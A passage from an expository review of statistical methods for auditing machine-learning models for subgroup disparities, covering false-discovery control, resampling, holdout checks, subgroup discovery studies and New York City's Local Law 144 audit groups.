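Slice Finder tests subgroups one at a time and stops when it has found enough, so it never produces the complete list of p-values that Benjamini–Hochberg needs. Chung and colleagues instead use alpha-investing, which treats the tolerance for false alarms as a budget.

In the standard version, the auditor might start with a budget of 0.05. Testing a subgroup at level a reduces the budget by a / (1 − a) if the result isn't significant, so a nonsignificant result at the 2% level leaves about 0.03. A significant result adds a fixed amount, often another 0.05. Testing stops when the budget runs out. This limits a quantity closely related to the false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags.

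The order of the tests matters, because a series of tests that find no disparity in broad subgroups can use up the budget before the program reaches the crossed ones. The method also assumes that earlier results don't raise a later test's chance of a false alarm. This may not hold when subgroups overlap, since a chance excess of errors among women makes one among young women more likely.

Slice Finder also tests only subgroups whose effect size already exceeds the user's minimum. Most subgroups with smaller effects would have failed the test, but because they are never tested, they don't use up any of the error budget. The real false discovery rate is therefore probably higher than the nominal one.

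### Resampling the audit data

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the uncertainty of each disparity by bootstrapping, and then apply Benjamini–Hochberg. Their method for flagging subgroups works as follows:

1. Draw a new table of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.

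2. Recalculate every subgroup's disparity, and repeat the process several hundred times.

3. Use the typical change in a subgroup's disparity from one table to another as its standard error.

4. Calculate a p-value for whether the disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and run Benjamini–Hochberg on the results.

Cherian and Candès proved that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the subgroups share no members, or if they overlap and the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether the classifier made a mistake. Yes-or-no outcomes make the p-values of overlapping subgroups rise and fall together in the way that Benjamini–Hochberg requires. The second case covers most audits of crossed subgroups, since selection rates and error rates are averages of yes-or-no outcomes.

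The proof concerns disparities in one direction, such as higher error rates, and assumes that the auditor knows the reference value in advance instead of estimating it from the same table. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work even when the auditor does estimate it that way. They ran 1,000 simulated audits of income predictions for Californians, and some of these audits broke the proof's assumptions. The false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% target at every sample size.

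The audit of the COMPAS data covered intersections of race, sex and age among 6,781 defendants. The paper gives the number of subgroups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. Those subgroups overlap heavily, so the flags may all reflect one problem.

### Empirical likelihood

Resampling thousands of records hundreds of times is slow. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid it by giving each person a weight. They find the weights closest to equal that would bring the disparity to a hypothetical value, such as zero. The more unequal the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against that value. A standard formula converts how unequal they are into a p-value.

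In simulations with two to ten groups and 2,000 to 8,000 records, regions designed to contain all the true disparities 95% of the time did so in 94–95% of runs, compared with 89–93% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 records, the whole simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about 2 seconds with a simplified version.

These results are less useful for crossed subgroups than they look. The joint test of all groups requires that no group's results can be calculated from those of the others. A full list of combinations breaks this condition because, for example, the results for women can be calculated from those for women on temporary contracts and women on permanent ones.

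Tang and colleagues use Benjamini–Hochberg to flag individual groups, but their guarantee for this method covers only groups that share no members. In their test, which used only two groups, at most 1.6% of flags were false on average, against a target of 5%.

### Testing against a tolerance

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) extends the approach with separate tests for two purposes. The certification test is for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful, so it flags a subgroup only when there is strong evidence that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The screening test is for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm.

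They simulated audits of 26 separate groups with about 38 people each and a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations. The table compares the certification test with the more sensitive of the two screening tests, both combined with Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% target:

| Simulated situation | Result measured | Certification | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparities | Audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
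| All disparities exactly at the tolerance | Audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Violations found | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Flags that were false, on average | 4% | 16% |

The certification test stayed within its error target but missed most violations. Screening found three times as many violations but also raised far more false flags. Its designers don't claim that Benjamini–Hochberg controls its errors.

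The screening test has a 30% chance of a false flag when no group has any disparity, which is hard to justify even for an early warning. One component of the test compares two halves of the same subgroup. Any difference between them is due to chance, so some flags are effectively random. An auditor who wants more sensitivity could instead use the certification test and accept a higher false discovery rate.

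The verdict also depends on the tolerance, meaning how large a difference the audit allows. In the COMPAS data, high-risk predictions were correct more often for black defendants than for white ones. Tang and colleagues found with 90% confidence that the difference was at least 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to show a violation of a 1-point tolerance, but not of a 3-point tolerance.

### JANUS: decoys and a holdout

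JANUS, the procedure in *Measurement Under Selection*, adds a check on new data. Repantis and colleagues used it to study a language model's mistakes, not fairness. However, the properties it tests work like subgroups, because each question either has a property or doesn't, and some properties combine others. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the list of properties without looking at the errors that the audit will test. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout, which is data set aside to check what the search finds.

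2. In the discovery set, measure the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.

3. Create "decoys" by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the questions. A decoy covers as many questions as the original property, but any link with the errors is accidental.

4. Find the smallest difference at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10%, and select the properties that reach it.

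5. Report a selected property only if the difference in the holdout has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in step 4 is

estimated false share = number of properties × share of decoys that pass / number of properties that pass

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 10 decoys (5%) pass. At that rate, about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 properties would pass by chance, so the estimated share of false positives among the 6 that passed is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%.

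#### Six patterns with two causes at most

The main experiment had 160 questions, each asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed a chain of three. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS tested five basic properties and five combinations, with 80 questions in each half of the data, and confirmed six patterns:

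| Property | Difference in discovery set (points) | Difference in holdout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusing extra rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusing extra rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

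Five of the six patterns involve a long chain, so they amount to one finding. JANUS doesn't limit overlap. A containment limit that considers the largest group first would have kept only "long chain" of these five. The sixth pattern is a lower error rate, which Repantis and colleagues treat as specific to this experiment.

The researchers had deliberately made the long-chain questions harder, so this tested whether JANUS could recover a known, very large effect. It did, but whether it confirmed the weaker patterns depended on how the data were divided. Over 200 random divisions, it confirmed "long chain" every time, the sixth pattern 144 times and the three-way combination 132 times.

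#### No confirmed patterns on public benchmarks

JANUS confirmed nothing on two public question sets, MuSiQue (150 questions that require facts from several paragraphs) and LongBench v2 (115 questions about long documents). None of the 7 eligible properties for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage.

SliceLine, which doesn't test for significance, still found groups in the same answers with error rates as high as 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. A list of such groups could lead an auditor to investigate problems that don't exist, although the fact that JANUS didn't report these groups doesn't prove that they are all due to chance.

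#### False reports compared with Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target selected the same six patterns in the main experiment and none on the benchmarks. An uncorrected 5% test selected only four. Benjamini–Hochberg can select more because its limit for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values is 6 × 0.10 / 10 = 0.06, which is above 0.05.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no property had a real link with them. This table gives the chance that each method reported at least one pattern anyway:

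| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout removed well over half of the false reports for both methods. The decoys performed worse than the standard correction, especially on LongBench v2, which had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With so few decoys, sometimes none reaches a difference that chance can easily produce, so the estimated share of false reports is zero. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys cut the final rate from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor who can calculate valid p-values therefore has good reason to use a holdout but little reason to use decoys.

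#### What JANUS could have missed

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a disparity that really exists. Repantis and colleagues estimated it by adding one real pattern to simulated data of the same size as each audit. The first three columns of percentages give the chance that JANUS confirmed the pattern:

| Simulated audit | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for about 80% power |
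|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS would therefore have missed a 15-point difference at least nine times in ten. Its empty results on the benchmarks are almost no evidence that differences of this size are absent.

Small samples are the main cause, but the 10-point minimum in the holdout also contributes. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass that check only about half the time, however large the sample, and smaller differences would pass less often as the sample grew. The loan audit's 4-point disparity would almost certainly fail. An auditor should therefore set the minimum well below the smallest disparity that matters.

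A holdout weakens an audit much less when there is more data. If the loan auditor split the 10,000 borrowers in half, each half would contain about 750 women on temporary contracts. An error rate of 14% would be 3.7 standard errors above average in each half, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests in the first half and a single test in the second.

A holdout also lets an auditor use the data to define the subgroups. Cherian and Candès suggest, for example, finding groups with a decision tree on one half of the data and testing them on the other. The check only works if the auditor doesn't adjust the subgroups after seeing the holdout results.

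### Counting significant disparities

The number of significant disparities can differ enormously between datasets. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* audited ordinary classifiers that had no fairness correction. It compared each subgroup's true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies, with everyone else's. The counts below are averages over ten random divisions of the data, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%:

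| Dataset | Prediction | Records tested | Subgroups | Significant disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 40,700 | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 2,483 | 35 | 27 |
| German Credit | Good credit | 500 | 31 | 0.3 |

These counts can overstate how many separate problems each model has. The paper sets no overlap limit when it crosses up to four features for Adult and three for the other two datasets, so one disparity can appear in many nested subgroups. The same gap also appears twice for a feature with two values, such as sex, because women's disparity relative to men is the reverse of men's relative to women.

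These results also do not show that the German Credit model is fairer than the Adult one. The German subgroups averaged only about 11 positive cases each. A separate experiment in the paper used artificial data with a 15-point gap planted in subgroups of different sizes. A test without correction for multiple comparisons detected the gap 9% of the time when subgroups had about 5 positive cases each, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. The German Credit audit would therefore probably have missed many 15-point gaps.

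### Why "no significant disparity" is not evidence of fairness

A test may show no significant disparity because the model is fair or because there is too little data. The confidence interval distinguishes the two. Suppose the loan model has an observed error rate of exactly 10% both for all 5,000 women and for a subgroup of 500 people, so neither has an observed disparity. The 95% interval is about ±0.8 percentage points for the women and ±2.6 for the smaller subgroup. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, the second interval widens to ±4.2. The data rule out a disparity of more than about 1 point for women, but the smaller subgroup could have one as large as the 4-point disparity the audit found elsewhere.

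*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* overlooks this distinction. Its algorithm labels a model's fairness "certified" whenever the p-value is at or above the chosen limit, so the owner of almost any model could get it certified by supplying very little data.

Cherian and Candès instead start by assuming that a subgroup's disparity exceeds the tolerance, and the auditor certifies the subgroup only if the data contradict this. To cover many subgroups at once, the method records the largest chance deviation across all of them in each resampled table, then sets the threshold above nearly all of these recorded values. Near-duplicate subgroups rarely produce a new largest deviation, so adding them raises the threshold less than it would under a Bonferroni correction.

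Such certificates require a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that should have been certified with 100 records, and 71% with 1,600. The guarantee also holds only in large samples. In another simulation, the target for the chance of at least one false certificate was 10%, but the actual chance was 17% with 400 records and 9.5% with 1,600.

If an audit can neither flag nor certify a subgroup, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating it as unresolved and reporting the observed disparity, its interval and the number of people. If an auditor has reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends looking at how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and how a protected attribute could affect the outcome. For example, an auditor of the German Credit model could check whether it penalises features that stand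 in for age. This check doesn't require hundreds of applicants from each subgroup.

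## Do discovered subgroups reveal unfairness that hand-chosen groups miss?

Most studies that compare discovered subgroups with hand-chosen groups find larger disparities in the discovered subgroups. The reason is harder to establish, because a discovery audit usually differs from a conventional one in three ways. It crosses protected attributes with one another, adds unprotected features such as disease severity or image quality, and uses a program to select which groups to report. Any of these differences could explain the larger disparities, and so could chance.

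As explained earlier, chance alone produces larger gaps in a longer list of smaller groups. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% for everybody, and an auditor divides 10,000 people into groups at random:

| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 500 | 5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 15 points |

A 15-point gap among a hundred subgroups may be due to chance, even though a 2-point gap between two halves of the data would be strong evidence of a real difference. A fair comparison has to check the discovered subgroups on fresh data or correct for the number of groups searched.

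### Hidden groups in medical images

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) compares two ways of grouping medical images. The researchers trained one model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They then grouped the images in the conventional way, by one recorded attribute at a time, such as sex, age or other diseases, and compared this with 15 groups found by a program called DOMINO.

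DOMINO clusters images instead of crossing features. A separate, ready-made image model turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. DOMINO then groups images that are similar in both these numbers and the diagnostic model's predictions. The version in this study doesn't use the correct diagnoses. Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, which contained 22,281 X-rays and 68,496 skin images.

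On the X-rays, the model was about 90% accurate on most clusters but less than 60% accurate on some. Grouping the images by recorded attributes did not reveal accuracy this low. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 15 clusters were equal in size and the model were equally accurate on all of them, the expected gap between best and worst would be about 3 percentage points, whereas the observed gap was about 30. On the skin images, the model correctly classified only 5% of the lesions in one cluster of 738.

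However, the design favours discovery. For the conventional method, Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average accuracy of all the recorded groups it belonged to, and averaging over many attributes makes those values more similar. The clusters also depend on the model's predictions. If a cluster collects X-rays on which the model is undecided, the model's accuracy there will be low almost by definition. A cluster of lesions that the model calls malignant will consist mostly of false alarms if cancer is rare. The 5% cluster fits this description because it contained only 17 malignant lesions, and the model must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the 721 benign ones. The gaps also grew as the researchers gave the predictions more weight.

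An experiment with a known answer is more convincing. The researchers added two marks to the X-rays, bright lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared on up to 80% of the diseased images and as few as 20% of the others, which encouraged the model to use them as shortcuts. An auditor who knew only about the lines would have found one gap and missed a much larger one caused by the tag. DOMINO, which had no information about either mark, found clusters that reflected the larger gap.

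For crossed subgroups, this is mainly a warning that the cause of a model's failures may not be in the table. The X-ray clusters matched sex, age and ethnicity poorly, and the skin clusters matched the lesion's colour and size better than the patient's sex. Crossing can combine only recorded features, so it would miss a hospital tag that nobody had recorded. Its advantage is that each subgroup comes with a description, whereas someone has to look through a cluster's images to work out what they share. The study doesn't show whether crossing the recorded attributes would have found the same failures.

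### Clinical risk in Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited models that forecast brain and memory measurements up to four years ahead. Each forecast comes with a range, whose width is set by a method called conformal prediction so that the ranges contain the true values at a promised rate, such as 90%, over all patients. The audit tested whether the ranges also achieved this rate within particular groups. A patient's visit counted as a success only if every measurement fell within its range.

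The data covered two cohorts of 400 and 658 people. The researchers used two forecasting models and nine attributes. For eight of the attributes, they named the highest-risk group before looking at the results. For sex, which had no obvious direction of risk, they chose men. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding clinical features without searching for subgroups. Groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity fell an average of 6.1 percentage points short of the promised frequency, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.9. The average shortfall for groups defined by sex, age, education or race was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.7.

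The second average hides some variation. These are the results for the smaller cohort with one of the two models and a promise of 90%:

| Group | Type | Visits | Successful ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dementia severity score | Clinical | 40 | 82.5% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | Clinical | 45 | 86.7% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | Clinical | 45 | 88.9% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | Clinical | 55 | 89.1% |
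| Aged 80 or over | Demographic | 103 | 85.4% |
| Men | Demographic | 277 | 90.6% |
| At most 12 years of education | Demographic | 56 | 91.1% |
| Non-white | Demographic | 81 | 95.1% |

People aged 80 or over fared worse than three of these four clinical groups, but the high figure for non-white patients offsets the older group's figure in the average. An ordinary audit by age, without clinical features, could also have shown that the promise failed for some patients.

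Most rows are weak evidence alone. The lowest figure, 82.5% of 40 visits, is only 1.6 standard errors below 90%. The average over both cohorts and both models is more reliable, but the shortfall varied a lot between them. With the smaller cohort and the model in the table, the clinical groups fell only about 2 points short on average across the 90% and 95% targets. Most of the overall average shortfall of 6.1 points must therefore come from the other cohort or the other model. The paper's most prominent figure, a shortfall in 57 of 68 cases, seems to include every case where either of two standard methods failed. The method that sets one width for the whole population failed in 44% of cases.

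Part of the contrast may also come from group size rather than the kind of feature. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far a large group can fall short. If the ranges fail for 10% of all patients, a group with 80% of the patients can have a failure rate of at most 12.5%, even if it contains every failure. Men were a larger group than the clinical groups, so their largest possible shortfall was smaller.

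The study also crossed some attributes. With a version of the method that used more patients to set the ranges, the success rate was 86.2% for carriers of the APOE4 gene, 75.0% for people with high severity scores and 63.6% for people with both. The last figure is based on only 22 visits, 14 of them successes, so it is at most suggestive.

### Faces in poor light

*CIFA*, the face-analysis audit mentioned earlier, tests models that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It combines race, gender and age, where a photo collection records them, with unprotected features such as brightness, sharpness, glasses or make-up. These are the accuracies for one of its two models:

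| Photo collection | Overall | Worst group by image feature alone | Worst crossed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (very bright) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurred) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, the worst crossed group was 26 points below the overall accuracy and 21 points below the worst group defined by an image feature alone. On CelebA, some part of the blurred group must have an accuracy of 89.3% or less, but it is missing from the CelebA row, probably because the audit left it out for being too small.

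*CIFA* doesn't report the worst group defined by race, gender and age alone, so its results can't show how much the image features add to an ordinary intersectional audit. The paper still concludes that demographic audits can hide large disparities.

The audit sets a minimum group size but doesn't report its value. An accuracy of 65.91% could mean 29 correct answers out of 44. If the true accuracy for a group of that size were 92.3%, a result this low would occur less than once in a million samples, so the model probably does have a real weakness on this group. The 26-point gap probably still overstates that weakness, because the audit identified the worst group and measured its accuracy on the same photographs.

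Retraining the model with more weight on rare groups raised the lowest group accuracy on UTKFace to 74.19%. The group that was worst before retraining had 44 examples, and no whole number of correct answers out of 44 gives that percentage, so a different group had probably become the worst. A developer who checked only the original group would have missed this.

### Which groups do health researchers check?

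*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI from 2020 to 2024. To define groups, 90% of the studies used protected characteristics, 19% socioeconomic factors, 14% clinical factors and 5% features of the health system or institution, with some using more than one kind. Groups like those in the Alzheimer's audit therefore seem to get little attention, but the review didn't measure how many disparities researchers missed.

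The same paper describes three case studies at Stanford Health Care. In each, the researchers identified vulnerable groups specific to the case by talking to the people involved with the system, without using a program to search for groups. The conversations were meant mainly to bring out conflicts of values. An auditor can therefore look beyond protected attributes without automatic discovery, and could use the same conversations to decide which features to cross.

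Roy and colleagues still fix their list of characteristics in advance, but use a longer one. Besides race, sex and age, their audit covers 12 social characteristics, including insurance, income, housing and access to care. They say an audit limited to race and sex would miss disparities linked to these characteristics. However, they built the social differences into their simulated patients, so the audit can't show how common such disparities are in real clinics.

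### Crossing protected attributes alone

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), an older study, comes closest to testing the effect of crossing alone. Kearns, Neel and colleagues asked whether the problem in their example of black men and white women arises in real data. They trained classifiers to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by one protected attribute at a time, then searched for disparities among groups defined by combinations of those attributes.

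On three of four datasets, classifiers trained to be fair on single attributes were considerably less fair to subgroups than classifiers trained to be fair to subgroups. On the fourth, about American law students, fairness on single attributes was almost enough. A small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this exception, because the law data had four, while the Adult census data had only three and still showed a large difference. Training for fairness on single attributes did reduce subgroup disparities on every dataset except one about school students, though by less than training for fairness to subgroups.

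The Communities and Crime data gave the clearest result. Each of its 1,994 records describes an American community, not a person, and the classifier predicts whether the community has a high rate of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly describe the racial make-up of the residents and the police, and incomes by race. Without a fairness constraint, the worst subgroup had a weighted disparity of 2.6 points, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rate for a group with 10% of the population. Training the classifier to treat subgroups equally cut this to less than 0.5 points but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. In Kearns and colleagues' original experiments on the same data, removing all the unfairness the auditor could find raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a classifier that labels every community low-crime.

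Crossing may not explain all of the difference. The single-attribute method could only split each continuous attribute at its average, so it may have missed disparities within the two resulting groups, whereas the subgroup search used weighted sums of the attributes. Kearns and colleagues also trained and audited on the same records, treating each dataset as the whole population. With 18 adjustable weights and fewer than 2,000 records, a search can fit some noise.

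In a smaller experiment, the researchers checked 400 subgroups defined only by the shares of white and black residents. Before applying any fairness constraint, they found a weighted disparity above 2 points in 61% of them. Unexpectedly, the classifier was more likely to wrongly label a community as high-crime if it had many white residents and few black ones. An audit by share of white residents alone would probably have found this, so it isn't evidence that crossing features helps.

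### Black men and older men in COMPAS

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) introduces a method called Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor names a protected class, such as black defendants, and the program searches for the subgroup within it that differs most significantly from similar people outside the class. For instance, it would compare black men with other men, not with the whole population. The program then corrects for the size of the search by comparing its best result with the best results it gets when there is no real bias.

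On the COMPAS data, the scan for racial bias in false positive rates picked out black men. The tool had labelled 44% of black men who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 19% of other men who did not reoffend. With both sexes included, the figures were 42% for black defendants and 20% for others. The search usefully showed that the gap was wider among men, at 25 points rather than 22, but an audit by race had already found most of the disparity.

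The scan for age bias found a disparity among men with at most five prior offences. In this group, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores, so COMPAS overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's. Across all defendants, the two age groups reoffended at similar rates when their scores were similar. This seems to be the best example here of a hidden disparity in real data, because the comparison by age alone showed no problem and the program corrected for the search.

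Boxer and colleagues also planted biases in partly artificial data and compared their method, Conditional Bias Scan, with GerryFair, the software from Kearns and colleagues. Conditional Bias Scan identified the affected people more accurately when the bias was confined to part of the protected class. When the bias affected the entire class, GerryFair did about as well on at least one type of bias. A detailed search thus adds little if the model treats everyone in a hand-chosen group equally badly.

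### Census groups defined by one feature

In the census experiment by Chung and colleagues, crossing contributed nothing to the top results. All five of the subgroups that Slice Finder listed first had a single condition. The table shows four of them beside two groups from a separate comparison in the same paper:

| Group | How it was chosen | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Men | By hand | 0.28 |
| People with doctorates | By hand | 0.33 |
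| Wives | By the program | 0.46 |
| Husbands | By the program | 0.52 |
| Married people | By the program | 0.58 |
| People with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 | By the program | 0.87 |

Effect sizes are in standard deviations of loss. The model's predictions were much worse for married people than for others, and an auditor who checked only sex and race wouldn't have seen this directly. But anyone who checked marital status would have found it without an automated search. The experiment assumed that every result was significant, which is reasonable for groups of thousands but less so for the 94 people with that capital gain.

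### Where does the gain come from?

The studies combine the possible sources of the gain differently:

| Study | Crosses protected attributes | Adds unprotected features | Program chooses groups | Protection against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Separate test images |
| Zhong and colleagues, main comparison | No | Yes | No | Groups named in advance |
| *CIFA* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimum size only |
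| Kearns and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Boxer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correction for the search |
| Chung and colleagues, census results | No | Yes | Yes | None in this experiment |

Only the Alzheimer's audit changes one thing at a time, since it adds clinical features without crossing them or searching for subgroups. The study of four datasets by Kearns and colleagues uses only protected attributes, but these form so many combinations that a program has to search them, so the results reflect crossing and searching together.

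None of these studies uses real data to test the effect of searching separately from the effect of the candidate list. A direct test would give experts and a program the same list of candidate subgroups, let each pick ten, and compare the disparities in those subgroups on fresh data. If the experts did as well as the program, the benefit would come from having a better list, and auditors could get the same benefit by asking for more features.

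The existing results support adding features more than crossing protected attributes. Crossing race with sex in COMPAS gained only 3 points, and single-attribute fairness was nearly sufficient for the law students. But the Communities and Crime results suggest that crossing can matter a great deal, and finding the hidden disparity among older men in COMPAS required both adding features and crossing attributes. An auditor has no obvious way to know in advance how much crossing will matter in their dataset.

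### Poor performance or unfair treatment?

A model can make more mistakes for one group without treating it unfairly. Chung and colleagues treat the higher loss for men in the census data as a sign of discrimination. They argue that a difference in accuracy implies a difference in true positive or false positive rates, and equal rates are their standard of fairness. This doesn't follow if the groups have different shares of high earners, as an invented example shows:

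| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are high earners | 10% | 40% |
| High earners whom the model identifies | 60% | 60% |
| Others whom it wrongly labels high earners | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate | 13% | 22% |

The model meets the standard exactly, yet its error rate is 9 points higher for group B because that group has more high earners, who are harder for the model to classify. Something similar could explain why the census model did badly on married people. An auditor who finds a high error rate should therefore look at each type of error separately and check whether the errors help or harm the people concerned.

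False positive rates can mislead too. In one simulation, Boxer and colleagues raised the true risk in one subgroup and raised the predictions to match, so the model remained accurate. Scans based on false positive rates still flagged the subgroup, while scans that compared people with the same predicted risk did not. The 25-point gap for black men may therefore partly reflect differences in recorded reoffending. The false positives can still harm the men who received them, but their cause affects what a developer could do about them.

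The direction of the errors is also informative. FairTree, Debelak's method described earlier, separates systematic errors from inconsistent ones. A model that consistently underestimates older applicants' qualifications disadvantages them. If it overestimates their qualifications as often as it underestimates them, it is unreliable for older applicants but doesn't clearly favour other applicants.

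Unreliable predictions can still do harm, so they are worth acting on whether or not anyone calls them unfair. In the Alzheimer's audit, much of the shortfall arose because forecasts for very ill patients had more extreme errors, so a range width that suited the whole population was too narrow for them. A doctor could then put too much trust in forecasts for the patients who most need cautious ones. Calculating a separate range for each group, and using more patients to do so, raised the success rate for the clinical groups by an average of 6.7 points.

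For the face models, the auditor would need to know whether poor images affect some people more than others. Suppose blurring lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% for white men and from 93% to 83% for black women. The model has a problem with blurred photographs, but it is about equally bad for both groups. If accuracy instead fell to 90% for the men and 70% for the women, the same blur would harm the women far more.

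Blur that lowers accuracy by the same amount for men and women can still widen the gap between them if one group has more blurred photographs. With the first set of figures, if 10% of the men's photographs and 40% of the women's were blurred, the overall accuracies would be 94% and 89%. An audit by race and sex would show a gap of 5 points, but the gap between photographs of the same quality would be only 2 points. The auditor should report both gaps, because the women experience the larger one even if the camera caused most of it.

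## When are hand-chosen protected groups the better choice?

Discovered subgroups often have larger disparities than hand-chosen groups, but a court, a regulator or a job applicant may need to know about a different disparity from the largest one. That is a good reason to name at least some groups before the audit.

The most practical reason to choose groups by hand is the law. In the United States, federal agencies generally treat a violation of the four-fifths rule as evidence of "adverse impact" when the groups are based on race, sex or ethnicity. This can be enough to start an investigation, though it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law (Bommasani, Bana et al., *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). A similar gap for people on temporary contracts doesn't count as such evidence by itself. The law is less settled for crossed groups. Many anti-discrimination laws don't explicitly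 protect combinations of characteristics, although some recent court rulings and newer laws do (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

A short list also gives each test more statistical power. Suppose that a subgroup of 500 people has a true error rate of 14%, and the auditor compares it with a fixed rate of 10%. The table shows the chance of detecting this disparity with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups tested:

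| Groups tested | Chance of detecting the disparity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

This advantage disappears if the affected subgroup isn't on the list.

A fixed list has the same groups every year, so readers can compare two versions of a model or two vendors' products. Applicants can also find themselves more easily in a table of men, women and familiar racial categories than in a list of subgroups such as "aged 30 to 59, part-time and born abroad". But the hiring platform that Bommasani and colleagues studied offered applicants around the world the US government's racial categories, which may not match how people outside the US describe themselves.

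### New York City's 23 groups

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, for example, uses a fixed list of groups. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit calculations.

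The auditor uses the categories from a federal employment form, which lists two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor calculates results for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and all 14 combinations of the two. That makes 23 groups, which matches the formula for all combinations (3 × 8 − 1). The rule therefore crosses two features in full, but regulators choose the features and their values.

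The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The auditor does this separately for sex, race and combinations of the two. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median applicant. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit has no pass or fail result.

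The rule also lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The city added this provision after public comments on an earlier draft.

The rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants, in which white men have the highest selection rate of the 14 combinations (52.2%). These are three of the 23 groups:

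| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

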